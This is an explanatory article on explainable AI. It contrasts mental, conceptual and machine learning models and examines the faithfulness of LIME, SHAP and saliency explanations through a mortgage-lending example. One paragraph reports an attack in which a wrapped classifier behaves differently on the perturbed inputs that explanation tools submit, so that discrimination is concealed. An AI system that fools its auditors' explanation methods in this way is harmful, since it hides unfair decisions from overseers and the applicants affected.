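# Mental models, conceptual models and machine learning models in explaining AI behaviour

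## What are mental models, conceptual models and machine learning models?

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of machine learning systems understandable to the people who build the systems, use them or are affected by their decisions. Researchers in the field use the word "model" for three things. A mental model is a person's beliefs about how a system works, which the person uses to predict and explain what the system does. A conceptual model is an explicit account of a system or its subject matter, such as a diagram or a document, that a group can share and criticise. A machine learning model is the function from inputs to outputs that a training algorithm has fitted to data.

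Suppose a bank uses a trained system to approve or deny mortgage applications. The loan officer has a mental model, which is some idea of how the system decides. The bank's analysts have drawn a conceptual model, a diagram of what an applicant, a loan and a decision are. The trained system is a machine learning model, which turns numbers about an applicant into an answer. The three may not agree, and each changes for different reasons, so even if they agree well at first, they can stop agreeing without the bank noticing.

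### Mental models as simulations

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Craik still thought that people reasoned with verbal rules, according to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the research that followed. Most cognitive scientists assumed that reasoning follows something like symbolic logic until Philip Johnson-Laird published the book *Mental Models* in 1983.

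According to Johnson-Laird's theory, people reason by imagining the possibilities that fit what they have heard or seen and drawing a conclusion from them. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) gives a spatial example. People learn that object A stands to the left of B, and B to the left of C. They also learn that D stands in front of A and E in front of C, and have to work out where D is relative to E. Someone applying formal rules would first have to derive that A is left of C, whereas someone picturing the layout can see straight away that D is on the left. If people did use the rules, the problem should become easier when E is in front of B instead, because the first derivation is no longer needed, but in experiments it becomes no easier.

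The theory also predicts that people make mistakes when they have to keep several possibilities in mind, because working memory is small. According to Johnson-Laird, people reasoning quickly and intuitively can build only one explicit model, and even those reasoning slowly and deliberately have trouble with more than about three. In one study, people read two statements about who was in which city, each of the form "one or the other, but not both". This left two possibilities, and just over 20% of participants from the general public drew an accurate conclusion. When the statements allowed both halves to be true, there were five possibilities and accuracy fell below 5%. Among Princeton students, accuracy fell from about 75% to under 30%. The most common answers fit only one possibility. Someone trying to follow a system with many interacting conditions will probably also work through only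 one scenario.

Some psychologists dispute the theory and hold that people use abstract rules instead of mental models, or alongside them, as Doyle and Ford (1997) report in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*. Doyle and Ford also complain that the term has no settled meaning, since some researchers call mental models deeply ingrained and others call them fleeting. This is partly because two research traditions use the term, as Gentner (2002) explains in *Mental Models, Psychology of*. Johnson-Laird's models are temporary representations that people build in working memory to solve a particular problem. The other tradition studies people's durable beliefs about subjects such as evaporation, electricity or a machine. Durable beliefs matter more for explaining an AI system, because a user such as a loan officer works with the same system for months. But to apply those beliefs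 to a case, the officer has to reason with them in working memory, which is limited.

### Norman's four things

In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman describes watching experienced users of pocket calculators solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, whichever type of calculator they had. This made sense on the four-function machine, because clearing all its registers took two presses, but the algebraic and stack calculators needed no clearing between problems. Some users called their habits superstition and kept them anyway. Norman thinks the habit is quite sensible, because one rule that works on every calculator takes only a few extra presses and spares the user from remembering what each machine needs.

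Norman concludes from such cases that mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget details, confuse similar devices, and have little ability to "run" a model in their heads. Their models are also usually technically inaccurate, but they must be functional, and people who keep using a device adjust their model until it gives workable results.

Norman then separates four things that are easy to run together:

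- the target system, *t*, which here is the calculator itself;
- the conceptual model of the target system, C(*t*), which a teacher, designer, scientist or engineer invents as an accurate, consistent and complete account;
- the user's mental model of the target system, M(*t*);
- the scientist's conceptualisation of that mental model, C(M(*t*)).

The last item matters because nobody observes M(*t*) directly. Every published statement about what users think is a C(M(*t*)), and it may be wrong. Doyle and Ford point out that asking people about their mental model can change it, and that people sometimes invent an explanation on the spot. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, also distinguishes descriptive accounts of what a user does know from prescriptive accounts of what a user should know. Designers mostly work with prescriptive accounts. For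 example, a bank that reports how its staff understand the mortgage system may only be reporting what its training slides were supposed to teach.

Norman also says that the parts of a mental model should correspond to things the person can observe. A calculator's user can read the display and try a sum again, but a mortgage applicant typically sees only a single yes or no, which is very little to build a model from.

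### A wrong theory that works

A mental model can be detailed even when it is wrong. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and found two theories of how they work. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on and off, and the furnace always runs at the same rate. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting produces more heat per minute. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, explained the valve theory in detail, including rules for using the thermostat, but in the same interview called himself ignorant about how these devices work.

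Kempton estimated, on thin evidence, that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. Of the 12 people in the focused interviews, two gave the theory in full and at least three in part. In a Welsh study of 38 houses, 62% of residents expected a cold house to reach the desired temperature sooner with the thermostat turned all the way up. Among 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would set the dial above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand.

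Kempton also had hourly thermostat records from 26 identical New Jersey townhouses. In one house the setting changed when people got up, went out or went to bed. In another it changed at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, as one would expect if someone were balancing heat gain and loss by hand. Gentner takes the records as evidence that the two models guide real behaviour. This seems a bit too strong, because Kempton had no interviews from those 26 houses, chose two of them to illustrate the patterns, and conceded that a family quarrel over the right temperature could produce the same frequent changes.

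There is better evidence that the valve theory often leads people to good decisions. Its believers turn the heat up in cold weather, which helps because the outlying rooms of many houses cool down then. They turn the dial up high on entering a cold house and feel comfortable sooner, because walls and clothes are still cold when the air reaches its normal temperature. They expect a lower setting to burn less fuel, and it does. One informant's husband, who reasoned from the feedback theory, argued that turning the heat down at night saves nothing because the furnace has to make up the difference in the morning. He was right about the thermostat but had no theory of how houses lose heat. For this reason, Kempton worried that converting everyone to the feedback theory might increase energy use overall. People who learn a correct explanation of one part of a system can make worse predictions than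 they did with the mistaken theory it replaced.

Corrections to a mental model may not last, either. When questioned, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain his parents' furnace. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found that householders held distinct and inaccurate models of heating systems.

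Wrong models can still cause harm. Gentner cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators saw high pressure in the coolant, inferred that there was too much of it, and pumped large amounts out. The level was in fact dangerously low, and the pressure was rising because the coolant was turning to steam. A rule that links pressure to quantity may work well under normal conditions, but the operators had no other model to use when it failed.

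### Learning a device with and without a model of it

Kempton studied beliefs that people had picked up on their own. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested what happens when people receive an accurate account of how a device works. The device was a control panel with switches, buttons and lights, and the aim was to make one light flash. Twenty people learned ten operating procedures by rote, eight of them for malfunctions. Another twenty first studied a description and a block diagram of the inside, with a *Star Trek* story in which power flowed through an energy booster into two accumulators and from there to a "phaser bank". They had to pass a quiz on this before receiving the same training. In a second experiment, with five people in each group, participants had to work out the procedures themselves.

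| Measure | Learned the device model | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Training time per procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures in three tests, the last a week later | 80% | 67% |
| Trials with a short-cut (possible in 25% of trials) | 10% | 2% |
| Actions tried per malfunction or fault-finding problem, second experiment | 8.8 | 16.9 |

Learning the device model took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so it made training longer overall. In 28% of their errors, people who had learned the model failed to press a firing button when they should have, because they had concluded too early that the device was dead. The figure for the rote group was 5%. In the second experiment, the rote group caught up by its final run. The model had shortened the search for procedures, but both groups ended up with procedures that were about equally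 efficient.

The explanation helped even though phasers do not exist and nobody learned how an accumulator works. Kieras and Bovair argue that knowledge of a mechanism is useful only if people can infer from it what to do, and that this knowledge can be quite superficial. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that the system's overall function and underlying principles were unimportant, and that people benefited from whatever let them infer the exact procedures. By that standard, a good account of the mortgage system for an applicant who wants to reapply would differ from a good account for an auditor, even if both were true.

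### Two senses of "conceptual model"

The block diagram of the phaser bank is a conceptual model in Norman's sense. It describes the device and comes from someone who knows the device. Its quality depends on whether it is accurate, consistent and complete.

Researchers in information systems, who study how organisations design and use databases and other software, use "conceptual model" differently, to mean a description of a part of the world that the software has to deal with. It is usually a diagram in which boxes represent entities, such as an applicant or a loan, and lines represent the relations between them. Each box lists the entity's attributes, such as income or loan amount. *Conceptual Alignment Method* (Maass, Castellanos and colleagues, 2023) describes how design teams negotiate such diagrams using a modelling grammar, a fixed set of constructs with rules for combining them.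 Teams use the diagram to build a database and to make sure that everyone on the project means the same thing by "loan".

The two senses rarely conflict for a thermostat, because a thermostat is not a model of anything. A trained mortgage system, however, is both Norman's target system *t* and a model of mortgage lending. A conceptual model in Norman's sense would describe which inputs the trained system uses and how they affect its output. The information systems diagram would define applicants and loans, and it would stay the same if the bank replaced the trained system with a coin toss. Both are conceptual models, since a group can share and criticise either, but only the first describes how the system reaches its decisions. Mental models can also be of lending or of the system, so a loan officer can know a great deal about lending and have a poor idea of what the system does.

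### How a training algorithm fits a model

Developers build a machine learning model from a table of past cases instead of writing its rules themselves. Each row is one mortgage application. One column holds the outcome, with 1 for approved and 0 for denied, and each other column is a feature, an input variable such as the applicant's income. The developers choose a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and use an algorithm to find good values for them.

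A very simple family has one parameter per feature:

score = *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × loan amount

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability of approval. Suppose that the current parameters are 0.05 and −0.01, and that the applicant earns 80 thousand dollars and wants to borrow 300 thousand. The score is 4 − 3 = 1, and the probability is about 0.73. A loss function measures how far this is from what happened. One common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. If the bank approved the application, the loss is 0.31. If the bank denied it, the loss is 1.31. The algorithm looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all *n* past cases as small as it can:

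minimise (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ; θ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the features of case *i*, *y*ᵢ is its outcome, *f* is the function and *L* is the loss. Developers then test the trained function on cases held out of training. The formula contains no term for fairness or good sense. If past officers rejected good applicants for a bad reason, and the features partly reveal that reason, reproducing the bad decisions lowers the loss.

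The models that banks and researchers prefer are harder to read than a rule with two parameters. *ConceptSuperimposition* (Maass, Castellanos and colleagues, 2022) uses XGBoost for its mortgage example. This method adds up many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A person can follow a single branch, which might check whether the loan exceeds some amount and then whether income falls below another. But the output is a sum over all the trees, and nobody chose any of the thresholds. Large neural networks have billions of parameters, none of which need correspond to an idea like "can afford the repayments".

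### Three ways to construct a model

*ConceptSuperimposition* distinguishes the three kinds of model by how they are formed. Individuals construct mental models, groups construct conceptual models by agreeing on them, and algorithms construct machine learning models from data. It treats information system design as keeping all three aligned and balancing them "by negotiation" until they reach a good enough equilibrium. The conceptual model mediates between the other two because people can inspect and discuss it. In *Conceptual Alignment Method*, Maass and colleagues call mental models and machine learning models equally difficult to access.

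Machine learning models and people are probably not hard to explain in the same way. Developers can print every parameter of a trained model and query it a million times without changing it, but they lack a translation into terms that a person can use. A loan officer, by contrast, can explain a judgment in such terms, but can report only part of what guides it and may change it while answering.

"Negotiation" is also a loose word here, because only the people on the project can negotiate. They change the data, the features, the loss function or the diagram, or they change their minds. The framework by itself provides no rule for choosing among these changes, though other branches of AI have formal methods for such choices. When a mental model contradicts the trained model or the data, Maass and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the person picked the wrong concepts for the situation,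 perception or measurement distorted the facts, or the concepts themselves are flawed. Their list omits at least one other possibility, which is that the training algorithm fitted an accidental pattern in the data and the person is right.

### The three models of a mortgage decision

The mortgage data in this work are public records of applications that US lenders received in 2020. The loan officer, the diagram and the trained system might each represent the same application as follows.

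The officer's mental model could consist of a few rules of thumb: income matters most, a large loan on a modest house is a bad sign, and the system tends to refuse loans with short terms. The last rule comes from two refusals the officer remembers from last spring. The officer can use these rules to tell an applicant what to expect, and has probably never written them down.

The bank's conceptual model is a diagram of four boxes connected by lines. *Applicant* has attributes such as income and age. *Loan application* has the property value, the loan type and the term. *Loan* has the amount and the total costs. *Decision* has a single attribute, the action the bank took. The diagram contains no weights or thresholds, so a reader cannot use it to predict whether a particular applicant will get a mortgage.

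The machine learning model takes a row of numbers and returns a probability. Maass, Castellanos and colleagues (2022), in *AI Explainability*, call the attributes of a conceptual model and the features of a dataset "natural counterparts". Income does correspond to a single feature, but loan type usually corresponds to several, because developers split a category like this into yes-or-no columns before training and the algorithm treats each column as a separate feature. Income may also affect the output a great deal for large loans and hardly at all for small ones. The officer's first rule would then be right for some applicants and useless for others, and the diagram would not show which.

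Some of this mismatch exists from the start. The design team agrees on the diagram, while data scientists choose and transform features based on their own mental models, and Maass and colleagues think differences between the two groups are inevitable. Companies add to the mismatch when they introduce a product badly. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a chapter of design guidance for AI products, warns that product creators often set wrong expectations by not fully explaining how the product works.

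The mismatch grows with use. When the bank retrains the system on newer applications, the function changes but the diagram on the wall stays the same. The officer forgets some details and forms new rules from recent refusals. Google PAIR notes that in products that adjust to feedback, what people do changes the machine learning model, which changes what people do next. Holstein and Satzger (2025) write in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* that studies of people working with AI have mostly focused on the design of the AI and the set-up of the collaboration, and have generally treated the human decision-maker as "fixed".

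## What makes an explanation accurate about the model?

Suppose the bank's system refuses an applicant, and the bank sends a letter giving an unstable work history as the reason. The applicant has changed jobs twice in a year and finds this convincing. But the system has no feature for work history, so the letter is wrong about why the system refused the application. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an explanation of a credit decision cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it.

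Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The bank's letter is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful letter can also be implausible. If the system marks applicants down for short loan terms, as the loan officer suspects, a faithful letter has to include this, and the applicant may well find it absurd.

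People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject users' better performance as evidence of faithfulness. In their invented example, a program highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see the highlights make better decisions because they trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights never show which words the model used. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. This seems right, since a plausible explanation supports a wrong prediction as well as it supports a right one.

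Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that is simpler than the model loses information, so it must be wrong for some inputs, and a critic who looks for them will find them. They would prefer to know whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs. For example, a method might describe the mortgage system well for ordinary loans and badly for the few very large ones.

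### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

An inaccurate explanation may contain false statements or leave things out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrow two terms from formal logic to distinguish these faults. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. Designers reduce soundness if they explain a system that adds up weighted features as a short set of rules, and they reduce completeness if they explain only some of its reasoning.

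A letter that reads "your loan was large for your income" may be entirely accurate and still omit dozens of other features. A table of weights taken from a simpler model can include every feature but may be slightly wrong in every row. Designers can reduce one fault by accepting more of the other, and experiments with users are needed to find out which fault distorts people's mental models more.

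The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar separation in its proposals for systems that are meant to be explainable. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these requirements:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
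- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process, or both.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The bank's letter about work history meets the requirements to give an explanation and to make it meaningful, since neither requires the explanation to be true. It fails on explanation accuracy because it misreports why the system refused the applicant. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was correct. Either kind of accuracy can occur without the other, so the refusal may still have been right.

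NIST does not set a measure or a threshold for explanation accuracy. It allows a brief explanation for one audience and a long one for another, and accepts that more detail can make an explanation more accurate but less useful to some readers. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the principle hard to enforce, because a bank could defend almost any omission as helpful to the reader. False statements are harder to excuse, so an auditor would do better to check soundness before completeness.

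### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

Most explanations of systems like the bank's are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its share in an output. One widely used method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It fits a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the trained system in the neighbourhood of one case:

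1. Take the applicant's row of features and make many copies with altered values.
2. Run the trained system on every copy and record its outputs.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the real applicant.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, usually with a penalty for complexity.
5. Report the linear model's coefficients as the attributions.

If *f* is the trained system, *g* the surrogate, π(*z*) the weight of copy *z* and Ω(*g*) the penalty, LIME chooses *g* to

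minimise Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

The method works on any system that accepts queries, because it doesn't need access to the system's parameters. But the answer depends on how widely the copies are spread. Suppose that, with the applicant's other features fixed, the system's output is 0.3 for incomes below 75 thousand dollars and 0.8 for incomes above it. Decision trees produce steps like this. If the applicant earns 80 thousand and the copies have incomes from 78 to 82 thousand, every output is 0.8 and income gets a coefficient of zero. If the copies are instead spread evenly from 60 to 100 thousand and weighted equally, the best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.18 for every 10 thousand dollars of income.

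The coefficient of zero is correct for small changes but misses the step just below the applicant's income. The coefficient of 0.18 correctly shows that higher earners do better in this range, but it would mislead this applicant, who would gain nothing by earning another 10 thousand. Someone who sees only the coefficient cannot tell which neighbourhood it describes.

### Shapley values

The other standard method, SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is based on game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. SHAP treats the features as the players and the system's output as the winnings. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, taken over all orders in which the features could be revealed.

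Suppose that the mortgage system uses only income and loan size. Its output is 0.2 when neither is known, 0.5 when only income is known, 0.4 when only loan size is known, and 0.9 when both are known. Two features can be revealed in two orders:

| Order | Income adds | Loan size adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then loan size | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Loan size, then income | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
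| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two values sum to 0.7, which is exactly the change from 0.2 to 0.9. For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *j* is

φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not include *j*, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those features are known. The factorial fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. With two features, this fraction is always one half. With 20 features there are about a million sets, so software takes shortcuts. According to *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, KernelSHAP approximates the values by sampling, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

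The Shapley values in the example omit an important feature of the system, the interaction between income and loan size. Income alone adds 0.3 and loan size alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.7. The extra 0.2 comes from the combination, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between them. A different system with outputs of 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 would have no such interaction, yet its Shapley values would also be 0.4 and 0.3. The attribution is therefore correct for both systems, but a reader couldn't use it to distinguish them.

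A trained system also needs a number in every column, so it can't accept "income unknown" as an input. The software fills in the unknown features with values from a baseline, usually other applicants in the training data, and averages the outputs. If the bank used only approved applicants as the baseline, and the system's average output for them was 0.85, the same applicant's attributions would sum to 0.05 instead of 0.7. Both totals are correct, because each compares the applicant with a different group.

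Filling in values one feature at a time can create applicants who could hardly exist, such as someone with a small income and a two-million-dollar mortgage. Conditional SHAP avoids this by drawing the missing values from applicants who resemble the real one in the known features. But it can give credit to features the system doesn't use. Suppose the system ignores age, and older applicants earn more. Once age is known, the software fills in a higher income for an older applicant, the output rises, and the method attributes the rise to age. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which completely irrelevant features received large attributions in this way.

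Dishonest developers can exploit the artificial applicants too. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues built a wrapper around a classifier. The wrapped classifier gave its usual outputs on real data but different ones on the slightly altered copies that a tool such as LIME submits. A lender could use this to discriminate among real applicants while the explanations showed no sign of it.

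Even an accurate attribution describes only the system. A value of 0.4 for income means that including this applicant's income raised this system's output by 0.4 on average, compared with this baseline. It does not mean that income causes people to repay their loans. Martens and colleagues distinguish between an applicant asking "why did the system deny me credit" and asking "why am I not credit-worthy". They report that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble keeping these questions apart.

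### Explanations that ignore the trained model

A faithful explanation should change if the model changes enough. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. They replaced the learned weights in trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, until no learned weights remained. After each step, they compared the new map with the original.

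Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network was random, and looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any learning. With Integrated Gradients, the bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, although the signs of the attributions no longer had any relation to the original. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit.

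People had presumably liked these maps because they outlined the object, which is where a person would look. The maps were plausible but not faithful to the model, and researchers had already widely adopted the method that produced them.

The failure may be less general than it appeared in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks on tasks designed so that each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed, which suggests that the original tasks had confounded the result. If a bird is the only object in an image, a good map and an edge detector will both outline it. The 2021 paper still accepts that a method whose output is independent of the model is useless for explaining that model.

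The bank could run this check on its letters by scrambling the trained system's parameters and generating new explanations for the same refused applicants. If the letters still give low income as the reason, they don't depend on what the system learned. Passing the check would prove much less than failing it, because a method can respond to the model and still describe it badly. A stricter test deletes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the model, and measures how much accuracy falls. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that many popular methods did no better than random rankings in a 2019 benchmark of this kind by Hooker and colleagues.

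### Methods that disagree

If the bank runs LIME and SHAP on the same refusal, it may get two different main reasons. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues tested whether methods pick out the same important features, put them in the same order, and agree on whether each feature counts for or against the outcome. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the study found median rank correlations below 0.5 across six methods and four benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 unrelated ones. Practitioners also had no reliable way to settle the disagreements, according to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026).

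Attribution methods often disagree because they measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't show that most of them are wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when methods share a baseline and a definition of "unknown", and that reported comparisons often fail this condition. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement mainly to how methods treat interactions and correlated features.

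The methods in the worked example disagree because they treat interactions differently. A method that starts from nothing and adds income gives it a value of 0.3, one that starts from the full application and removes income gives it 0.5, and the Shapley formula gives it 0.4. All three numbers are correct. The 0.5 is how far the output would fall if the system did not have this applicant's income. The bank should decide which question its letter will answer before it chooses a method, and should state that question in the letter. *GRANITE* instead divides the cases into regions where interactions and correlations have little influence, so that the methods agree within each region. The drawback is that this gives several explanations of the system instead of one.

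Some disagreement has no such justification. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes how a single method's attributions change with its settings. Martens and colleagues mention a credit example in which running an approximate SHAP calculation with two different random seeds gives two different sets of important features, although the reason an applicant receives should not depend on the seed.

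Agreement between explanation methods still makes it less likely that a result is an artefact of one technique. On a German credit dataset, *XALIGN* found similar patterns across TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME for the duration of the loan, its amount and the status of the applicant's checking account. This agreement does not show that the relationships the model learned are correct or causal. Since TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, their agreement with each other should count as weaker evidence than their agreement with LIME.

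### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

A refused applicant often wants to know what to change. A positive attribution for income does not, in general, imply that more income would raise the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method with two properties. The first, which the paper calls completeness, is that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output over the baseline. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to describing the whole system. The second, linearity, is that when a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

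If a system uses only income, its average output over the baseline is 0.2, and its output for one applicant is 0.6, then the attribution for income must equal the difference, 0.4. It would be 0.4 whether the output was rising, flat or falling at that applicant's income. The attribution therefore doesn't show how a small change in income would affect the output.

The general theorem extends this to many features. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any attribution to a feature and any behaviour near the applicant, it contains a model with both. So no rule for inferring from the attribution whether more income would help can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. For any such rule, the lowest chance of being right among models where more income would help and the lowest chance among models where it would not add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also reaches.

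This result is about worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on networks trained on real data. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. For a sample of test cases, they moved one feature at a time up and down by a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the network responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all methods were near chance on images.

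The theorem also assumes that the class of models can represent piecewise linear functions, as neural networks can. XGBoost produces step functions, so the theorem as stated does not cover the bank's system. The same problem can still arise there, however, because the single-feature example works just as well with step functions.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival, an inference those values don't support. They suggest querying the model directly instead. To find out whether a smaller loan would get the applicant approved, the bank can enter the smaller amount and check the output. Testing a few realistic changes for one applicant takes seconds, but testing many features at once takes far more queries. In one example with ten features, and under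 an assumption about how fast the output can change, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to detect with over 90% reliability whether the model is sensitive to them.

### Reasons that change when the bank retrains

The latest impossibility result concerns rankings of features by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the developers retrain, and decisive about every pair of features. Suppose that income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information. Then two equally good models can exist, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio. A faithful ranking would put income above the ratio for one model and below it for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can avoid this conflict only by declaring a tie,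 and then it is no longer decisive about that pair.

In a simulation, Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 XGBoost models with different random seeds. For 43.2% of 6,602 denied applicants, the top reason for denial depended on which model was used. Across 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair of features that swapped places in more than 10% of comparisons.

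Their introduction compares a credit report that cites income as the main adverse factor to a coin flip, but their results vary. In another simulation, income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped places in the importance ranking only 8% of the time. In real data on 32,581 loans from the lender Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable. The ranking becomes arbitrary only when features are both correlated and about equally important, so a bank has to test its own system to know whether it has the problem.

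As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average the Shapley values of 25 or more retrained models and report ties where the order remains unclear. This is a good way to learn which features tend to matter for models trained on these data. It is less suitable for a letter to an applicant, because a single model made the decision. If that model relied on salary and most of the others would have relied on bonuses, a letter based on the average would be stable but unfaithful to the model that made the decision. It would be better for the letter to report the feature the deployed model relied on, and the bank's auditors should know that a retrained model might have relied on a different feature.

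This also weakens an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers often treat two models as reasoning alike if and only if they make the same predictions, and so call a method unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models whose predictions match. But *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* finds different attributions for models of different types whose predictions agree. Two systems can make the same predictions for every real applicant but different ones for the artificial applicants that SHAP constructs, so a difference between their explanations may be accurate.

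### Models that need no second model

One response to this record is to stop explaining complicated models and use simple ones, as Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A surrogate must be wrong about some cases, because one that always matched the original could replace it. The person affected does not know whether theirs is one of those cases. Rudin prefers models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points table. In one of Rudin's examples, a model with a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in Florida data about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

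According to Phillips and colleagues, Rudin would allow an opaque model in a high-stakes decision only if someone can prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate. Others hold that readable models are generally less accurate. Rudin's position looks strong for mortgages. The data are a table with meaningful columns, the stakes for applicants are high, and a bank can find out fairly easily how much accuracy it would lose by using a points table. With a points table, a refused applicant could see the points, add them up and check the result, which no attribution method allows.

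Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Many researchers thought attention weights, which show how strongly a language model connects words, were an explanation built into the model, until later work cast doubt on this. A points table for mortgages would probably pass such a test, unless some of its columns were the outputs of other models.

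A readable model can also give arbitrary reasons. The Lasso, a linear model that sets most weights to exactly zero, is a popular way to get a short formula. Caraker and colleagues show that it is the extreme case of the problem they describe. Given two interchangeable features, it may keep one and drop the other, then do the reverse after retraining. The applicant would get a reason that was perfectly faithful to the model but depended on an accident of training.

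### Useful falsehoods

Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), answers the charge that surrogates merely rationalise what a system did. Scientists constantly use models that misrepresent their subject. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, but it still helps people understand why a sealed container bursts when heated. Fleisher argues that explanation methods should be seen as idealised models of this kind, which can give real understanding of a system that works quite differently. Andrés Páez similarly proposes, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that the aim should be understanding, that a strict requirement of truth is impossible to meet for many machine learning models, and that approximate models are the best way to understand such a system as a whole.

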